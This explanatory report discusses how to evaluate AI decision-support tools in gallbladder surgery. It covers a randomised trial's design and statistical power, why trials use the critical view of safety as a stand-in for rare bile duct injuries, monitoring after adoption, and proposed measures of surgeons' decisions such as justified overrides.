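According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, ten surgeons or fellows at two hospitals are each due to perform five gallbladder removals, 50 in all. The researchers group the surgeons by experience before randomising them (registry entry reposted by Syfrah, 2025). Half use GoNoGoNet and DeepCVS, which a research coordinator runs on a separate monitor, and the others operate as usual. The main outcome is whether the surgeon fully achieves the critical view of safety. Expert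 surgeons judge this from video without knowing which group they are watching. The researchers also record how much of the dissection stays above a "line of safety", what surgeons and observers report, and patients' outcomes over the next 30 days.

Randomising surgeons instead of patients is sensible, because a surgeon who has used the display may operate differently afterwards even without it. But it weakens the statistics. If surgeons obtain the view in 15% of ordinary operations, 25 operations per group could reliably detect only a rise to about 50%. Five operations by one surgeon also tend to resemble each other, so they are worth fewer than five by different surgeons:

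effective number = 25 / (1 + (5 − 1) × ICC)

ICC measures the resemblance, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). At an ICC of 0.2, the 25 operations provide about as much information as 14 independent ones, and the percentage would have to rise to roughly 60% for the study to detect the change reliably. A smaller benefit could easily go undetected, so a negative result would not show that the tools are useless.

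A positive result would also need careful interpretation. DeepCVS shows the surgeon which of the three criteria are missing, and the reviewers then score the same three criteria. This reminder could raise the score without making the surgeon better at recognising a misleading view. Because surgeons in the AI group use both tools, the trial also cannot separate one tool's effect from the other's.

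The trial began in September 2025, and the researchers expected to finish in July 2026. A later copy of the entry at Clinical Trials Finder still lists it as recruiting, and no results seem to have appeared. The trial is meant to test whether the green and red zones reduce errors, but a fundraising page from the same hospital network, UHN Foundation's *In skilled hands*, already describes them as "significantly reducing the chance of error".

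Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested AI-supported coaching in another randomised trial, *Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance*. According to the hepatocystic anatomy review, the trial included 18 surgeons from ten hospitals, and coaching improved their performance scores and helped them achieve the critical view more often. The Toronto trial compares live assistance only with ordinary practice. Comparing live assistance with coaching would be a tougher test, and could show whether a hospital can get the same benefit without putting anything on the surgeon's screen.

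### Why trials do not count injuries

Patients care about injuries, not about whether a photograph meets three criteria. Trials use the critical view as a substitute because injuries are so rare. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In this formula, p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the tool. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a tool that halves bile duct injuries from 0.3% to 0.15%:

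n = 7.84 × (0.002991 + 0.001498) / 0.0015² ≈ 15,600

| Outcome | Change to detect | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| Bile duct injury | 0.3% to 0.15% (half prevented) | About 15,600 |
| Bile duct injury | 0.3% to 0.19% (36% prevented, as in the earlier example) | About 33,000 |
| Complete critical view | 15% to 30% | About 120 |
| Complete critical view | 15% to 50% | About 24 |

Even the first trial would need more than 31,000 patients, and its result would depend on about 47 injuries in one group and 23 in the other. If each surgeon removed 100 gallbladders a year, the trial would need more than 300 surgeons for a year. Randomising by surgeon or hospital would require even more patients.

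A substitute outcome is useful only if improving it also improves the outcomes patients care about, and there is only weak evidence that this is true of the critical view. A tool might also help surgeons obtain the view in easy operations but not when the tissue is badly scarred. The trial would then look like a clear success even though the most dangerous operations were no safer. Reporting results for inflamed gallbladders separately would reveal this, but 50 operations are too few to split into groups.

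Trials of other tools have the same limitation. The HYPE trial, described in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning approaches for patient safety in complex surgery*, used 60 planned operations to test software that warns of low blood pressure. A measure combining how far and for how long blood pressure fell too low was 0.10 mmHg with the warnings and 0.44 mmHg without them. A warning cannot raise blood pressure by itself, so the staff must have acted differently. This is stronger evidence of changed decisions than there is for any gallbladder tool, but the trial was too small to show whether fewer patients suffered lasting harm.

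The hepatocystic anatomy review suggests larger trials that either randomise whole hospitals or introduce the tool at one hospital after another in random order. Introducing it in stages lets every hospital have the tool eventually, but researchers must then separate its effect from other improvements over the same period. Researchers could judge the critical view from video in the short term and use national registries to count injuries over several years.

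### Monitoring after adoption

Hospitals have started using AI tools in surgery before such trials have been done. The Independent's *UK-first operation uses AI tool dubbed an ‘extra helping arm’* (2026) reports that in June, surgeons at St Mark's, a London bowel hospital, became the first outside Japan to use Eureka, which colours tissues on a screen during surgery. Once a tool is in routine use, monitoring may be the only way to find rare failures, or a loss of accuracy when a hospital changes its cameras.

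The hepatocystic anatomy review includes one report of this kind, on SurgSmart, which assesses the critical view from video. After three hospitals adopted it, 15 of 18 surgeons improved their scores for the quality of the view. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, so surgeons may have improved because they took more care when they knew they were being scored. That would still help patients but might not last.

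Reports of harm are just as hard to interpret without a comparison. In 2021, Acclarent announced that it had added AI to TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, which carries a Reuters investigation, says that US regulators received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunction or injury in the device's first three years or so, and at least 100 after the AI was added. According to Ground News' article of the same title, the manufacturer, Integra LifeSciences, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi, and that there is "no credible evidence" linking the AI to injuries.

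Nobody can tell from these counts whether the device became more dangerous, because surgeons may have used it more often and publicity can prompt people to report problems. To find out, a hospital or regulator would need the number of operations before and after the change, and a recording of what the software displayed in each reported case. A hospital that adopts a gallbladder tool should keep both from the first day.

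Monitoring should also cover whether staff get what they expected from the tool. In January 2026, *JAMA Surgery* published interviews with 30 surgeons and 17 people in charge of introducing the OR Black Box at three large academic centres. The system records sound, video and patient data during operations. Its software stores videos, picks out unusual cases for review and rates how well teams follow safety checklists (Maikhuri, 2026, *Gaps Between Surgeon Expectations and Real-World Effects of Intraoperative Artificial Intelligence*).

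Of the surgeons, 57% were neutral about the system, 37% positive and 7% negative. The interviews revealed four disappointments: the AI needed much more training before people could use it, getting data about a case was slow and difficult, the system was poor at predicting complications, and it led to little published research. In HCPLive's *Bringing AI to the OR*, Courtney Balentine, one of the researchers, describes the attitude behind some of this disappointment: "It's AI, so it must do everything".

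The OR Black Box does not advise surgeons during an operation, so the study provides little evidence about whether live advice works. It does show that a well-funded hospital can install a tool without it becoming useful to surgeons. Maikhuri recommends small pilots, which a hospital can end cheaply if they fail. A team could also list beforehand the tasks the tool will not do, such as finding a duct hidden behind scar tissue, and check after a month whether surgeons remember them.

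### Measures drawn from the decision models

None of the outcomes so far measures a decision directly. They record what the surgeon exposed before cutting (the critical view) and what happened afterwards (an injury). Evaluations could also use three measures based on the decision models: whether surgeons slow down in time, revise the plan when the findings call for it, and override the tool for good reason. No published study seems to have validated any of these proposed measures as a test of an AI tool. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) describes some related measures that are better supported.

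| Measure | How to take it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons (NOTSS) | Observers rate situation awareness, decision-making, teamwork and leadership | In international use; predicts adverse events independently of technical skill |
| Video competency scores | Experts rate each step of a recorded operation | Reliability of 0.88 out of 1 for a rectal cancer operation; each operation needs its own score |
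| Critical view of safety | Experts check three criteria on video | Widely accepted; weak evidence that it prevents injuries |
| Timely slowing down | Time from a visible warning sign to the surgeon's response | Not validated |
| Revised plans | Whether the surgeon changes the plan when new findings require it | Not validated |
| Justified overrides | How often the surgeon rejects wrong advice and accepts right advice | Not validated |

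NOTSS is the natural starting point because it covers situation awareness and decision-making, but it rates a surgeon's behaviour in broad categories, so a tool that improves one decision just before clipping might barely change the rating.

Slowing down is easiest to measure in simulation, where researchers can decide when the warning sign appears. They might show an artery in an unusual place and time how long the surgeon takes to stop, ask a question or change the dissection. Some surgeons will respond in ways that can't be observed, so the researchers should also interview them straight afterwards, as Groenier and colleagues did with radiologists. The simulation should also include stretches in which nothing is wrong, because a tool that interrupts constantly will make everyone slow down sooner, even when there is no reason to.

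In real operations, researchers would have to rely on experts to say when the surgeon should have slowed down, and St-Martin's experts often disagreed. They could restrict the measure to moments on which nearly all experts agree, but this would leave out the subtler ones. Planned pauses are simpler to measure. Mascagni and colleagues describe StOP?, a short briefing in which the surgeon halts the operation to summarise progress, explain the next steps and invite concerns. Studies have linked it to better communication, and software is starting to detect these briefings from sound and video. Researchers could therefore record whether a pause took place before clipping, but not whether anyone used it to think.

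Researchers could measure when surgeons revise their plans by running a simulated case, releasing clues like those in the invented Mirizzi case one at a time, and asking surgeons to state their plan aloud at fixed points. A useful tool would lead surgeons to change the plan after fewer clues. Some cases should have a wide tube that really is a swollen cystic duct, because a tool that pushes surgeons to abandon safe operations would also produce more revisions.

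Researchers should report both the share of wrong advice that surgeons reject and the share of right advice that they accept, because the overall override rate doesn't separate good overrides from bad ones. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice 100 times and is right 90 times. A surgeon who rejects only the ten wrong pieces of advice makes 100 correct decisions. A surgeon who rejects ten right ones and accepts all the wrong ones makes 80, with the same override rate of 10%.

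Checking whether the tool's advice was right is straightforward in simulation, where researchers know the right answer and can insert errors on purpose. In the operating room, the check requires an X-ray of the ducts or experts who review the video without knowing how the patient fared, so that hindsight doesn't bias them. The hepatocystic anatomy review found that studies of live use reported overrides inconsistently. Recording overrides would take little work. The software would have to save what it displayed and when, and the surgeon would give a reason for each disagreement after the operation.
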